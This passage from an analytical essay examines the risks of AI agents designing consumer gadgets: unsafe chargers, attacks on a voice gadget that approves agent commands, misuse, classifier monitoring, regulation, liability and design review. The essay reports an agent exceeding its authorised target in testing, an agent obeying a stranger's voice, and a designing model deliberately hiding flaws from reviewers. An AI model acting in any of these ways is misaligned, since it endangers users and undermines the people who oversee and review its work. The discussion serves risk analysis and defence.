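and the heat is about 137 watts, more than twice the output of a typical soldering iron, inside a closed plastic box. Many cells come with a small protection circuit that cuts off such a current. An agent looking for the thinnest or cheapest battery might choose one without it.

Beek argues that AI should do well at electronics because "it's pure physics, so you can actually check". That is true of the current in a short circuit, but someone has to think of checking it, and some dangerous faults look like good performance. On one type of charging chip, the current in milliamps is 1,000 divided by the value of a resistor in kilohms. If the cell's maker allows 500 milliamps, the right resistor is 2 kilohms. With a 1-kilohm resistor, the gadget charges at 1,000 milliamps and is ready in roughly half the time, which a tester could easily count as a success. The automatic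 electrical checks would still pass, and the damage to the cell might show up months later.

Under IEC 62368-1, the main international safety standard for audio and computing equipment, a test laboratory deliberately disconnects or short-circuits components one at a time and checks that the device stays safe. This would expose a gadget that relies only on firmware to prevent overheating, since a frozen program can't stop the charger. An AI agent could run a similar test in simulation before anyone builds the circuit board.

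Inexperienced designers most need such checks and may be the least likely to run them. An experienced engineer would probably have questioned the door opener's wiring, but Beek wants to open hardware design to people who can't do it now.

### Attackers

A gadget that can instruct a coding agent lets its owner conveniently run commands on a computer, and an attacker who takes over the gadget may be able to run them too. Hobbyists already build such devices. WIRED describes Clawy, a toy-like bot that Marc Vermeeren made with Schematik to help manage Claude sessions. The voice gadget would need at least four protections.

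The computer should accept messages only from the gadget its owner has paired with it. Risky commands should require a button press, not voice alone, because the word "approve" could also come from a visitor or a video playing in the room.

The owner might let the gadget approve a test run but not the deletion of files. The computer's software should enforce that limit, because an attacker who replaces the gadget's firmware can remove any limit stored on the gadget.

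The maker signs each firmware update with a secret key, and the gadget installs it only if the signature matches a public key stored in the chip. Without this check, anyone who can send the gadget a file could take it over.

The gadget has to store the Wi-Fi password, and a thief can often read it from an unencrypted memory chip in minutes. The Codex login should stay on the computer, and the gadget should hold only a limited key that the owner can cancel.

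Small omissions can undo these protections. If the gadget uses a fixed six-digit pairing code and accepts ten guesses a second, an attacker will find the code in about 14 hours on average. With a limit of five guesses an hour, the average rises to 11 years. A functional test won't reveal a missing limit, because the gadget works just as well for its owner without one.

Astra itself could be good at finding such flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rates it as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A cheap gadget is a much easier target.

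A careful maker would want a model this strong to attack the firmware before release. But OpenAI restricts access to the strongest cyber tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and has warned that its safeguards may flag legitimate work as misuse. These safeguards could slow or stop long-running agent tasks, such as a week-long hardware design, even when they are unrelated to security. Asking Astra to break into the finished gadget would look even more like misuse.

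The agent might also do more than its owner asked. In OpenAI's test of models facing difficult or impossible tasks, Astra never went beyond its authorised target, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards. That is a big improvement, although if the test had 100 cases, Astra's true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The test also doesn't address the problem the gadget creates, which is that an agent may obey a stranger's voice while staying within what it treats as its owner's instructions.

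### Misuse

Some people will want a harmful device, such as a weapon part or a hidden microphone. Stopping them is difficult because the design files often look harmless. A baby monitor and a listening device for spying on a colleague contain much the same components and differ mainly in where someone puts them.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company handles the severe risks that Californian and European AI laws cover. Its four risk categories are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The harms it covers include single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Ordinary weapon parts and covert surveillance devices aren't among the categories, presumably because one such device rarely does harm on that scale.

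OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 did prohibit using its services to develop weapons, including conventional ones, but that is different from publishing a test of how much a model can help develop them. The framework sets a tier for a model that could complete the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat through connected equipment, without human intervention. It has no equivalent tier for mechanical or electronic design. If models keep getting better at designing complete devices, OpenAI will have a stronger reason to add one.

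OpenAI relies partly on monitoring how people use its models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists blocking safeguards and monitoring among its methods, and the framework mentions automated classifiers backed by human review. This is hard when misuse is rare. If 100 of a million hardware requests are for covert surveillance, a classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Blocking every flagged request would mostly stop honest engineers, and a person reviewing the flags would dismiss more than a hundred for each real case.

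An agent that designs the whole device has more context to spot misuse than one that draws a single bracket. The casing, the battery life and the lack of a light or label may together suggest a purpose that no single file would. A determined person can avoid detection by splitting the work among several accounts or using an open model.

U.S. law is another check. It is a federal crime to make or sell a device knowing that its design makes it primarily useful for secretly intercepting conversations. This gives contract manufacturers good reason to refuse suspicious orders, but someone with a 3D printer and a soldering iron can build a device without a manufacturer.

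### Approval before sale

The main product laws apply the same way whether a person or a model designed the device. The company that puts its name on the device must make sure the device complies.

In the United States, a device with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth generally needs certification under Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules, based on laboratory measurements of its radio signals. Using a pre-approved radio module avoids much of this work, but the maker still has to check the finished device for interference. The FCC exempts people who build up to five devices for their own use, which would cover many hobbyists.

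No federal agency has to approve the electrical safety of an ordinary low-voltage gadget before it goes on sale. Many retailers require a certificate from a laboratory such as UL, but a company that sells from its own website might reach its first customers without any outside safety test. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall if a product turns out to be dangerous.

In the European Union, the maker puts a CE mark on the product and signs a declaration that it meets the relevant laws. For a gadget with a radio, the Radio Equipment Directive covers safety, interference and use of the airwaves. Since August 2025 it has also covered the cybersecurity of most internet-connected radio devices. Makers can often assess their own products if they follow the recognised standards. They must also keep technical documents, including a risk analysis. An AI agent can draft the analysis,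 but the person who signs the declaration needs to understand it.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act adds security requirements for almost every product with a data connection. As adopted in 2024, it phases in as follows:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The act enters into force |
| 11 September 2026 | Makers must report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours |
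| 11 December 2027 | New products must meet the full security requirements, and makers must handle flaws throughout a support period |

The support period is normally at least five years, so a gadget that took a week to design could need security updates for that long. Whoever maintains it will need to understand firmware that no person wrote.

Approval also limits how much a company gains from fast redesign. A laboratory tests particular units, so a new antenna position or battery can invalidate some of the results. If testing takes three weeks and the agent produces an improved board every two days, the company has to choose one version to test and leave the others for later. Nobody has reported an attempt to certify OpenAI's device.

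### Who pays for a fault

If an approved gadget still burns down someone's house, the victim will normally pursue the company that sold it. Arguing that an AI model chose the resistor is unlikely to help the company much.

In the EU, a new product liability directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. A company that has a product designed and sells it under its own name counts as the manufacturer, and that description fits a business that uses an AI agent to design its product.

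The directive also treats software and digital manufacturing files as products, so a file that controls a factory's machines could be defective by itself. The liability of companies that sell AI-written design files is unsettled. Courts will probably have to decide how far responsibility extends to the developer of the AI model, which is less directly involved.

In many US states, a victim who claims that a design was defective has to show that a reasonable, safer alternative existed. AI agents could make this easier, since the victim's lawyers can ask one for alternatives. The company's logs might also contain a safer version that somebody rejected to save 20 cents. But a log of careful tests could help the company defend itself.

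### Can human reviewers keep up?

Nearly all these checks require a competent person to look at the design at some point. That person's time becomes scarce if agents produce designs much faster.

Suppose an engineer spends eight hours checking each board and finds 80% of its serious faults. With two new boards a week and four serious faults in each, the engineer misses 1.6 faults a week. If an agent raises the number of boards to eight, a 40-hour week leaves five hours for each. If the engineer then finds only 60% of the faults, 12.8 get through each week, eight times as many.

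This is too pessimistic if most of the agent's versions never reach a factory. The engineer can ignore the discarded ones and give a full day to the board that somebody is about to order. After the first review, software can list what changed, which makes the next review quicker. But a one-line change on the board can break something in another file, as the voice gadget's pin swap did.

It is easier to give reviewers enough time than to keep them attentive. A reviewer who has approved 50 clean designs will probably look less carefully at the next. One way to measure this is to plant faults in a design and count how many the reviewer finds. If the reviewer finds seven of ten planted faults and 14 real ones, a reasonable estimate is that 14 is also 70% of the real faults, so the design had 20 and six remain. Real faults are often harder to spot than planted ones, so this estimate will often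 be too low.

### A second model as reviewer

OpenAI's hardware teams already use models to review designs, with good reason. A model can compare every part with its datasheet in every version of a design for a few dollars. If a person and a model each miss 20% of faults, and their misses are unrelated, only 4% get past both.

Two models often miss the same faults, particularly if the models come from the same developer. An agent that checks its own work will already have fixed the faults it can recognise, say 80 out of 100. A reviewer with different strengths might catch 16 of the remaining 20, whereas a second copy of the same model might catch only five because it misreads the same datasheets in the same way.

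False alarms also take up engineers' time. If the reviewing model makes 50 comments on a board and an engineer needs six minutes to judge each, checking them all takes five hours, as long as the rushed review above.

The designing model could also hide a fault deliberately, though no evidence suggests that Astra did. OpenAI's framework has three tiers for loss of control, and the second includes models that can insert subtle flaws that "survive expert review". The framework's example concerns software projects, which would include a gadget's firmware. A reviewing model could be fooled as well, especially if it reads the designer's own explanation of why an odd-looking connection is safe.

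Companies can reduce these problems by using an AI reviewer from a different developer and giving it the design files and datasheets without the designer's comments. They can also test the reviewer by planting faults in the design, as they would test a person. I expect a reviewer set up this way to be well worth its cost for most of the board.

The engineer can then spend most of their time on the parts that could hurt someone, such as the battery, the charger and the commands the gadget may approve. For those parts, a person should also measure the finished device, because two models can output the same charging current while the real resistor produces a different one.
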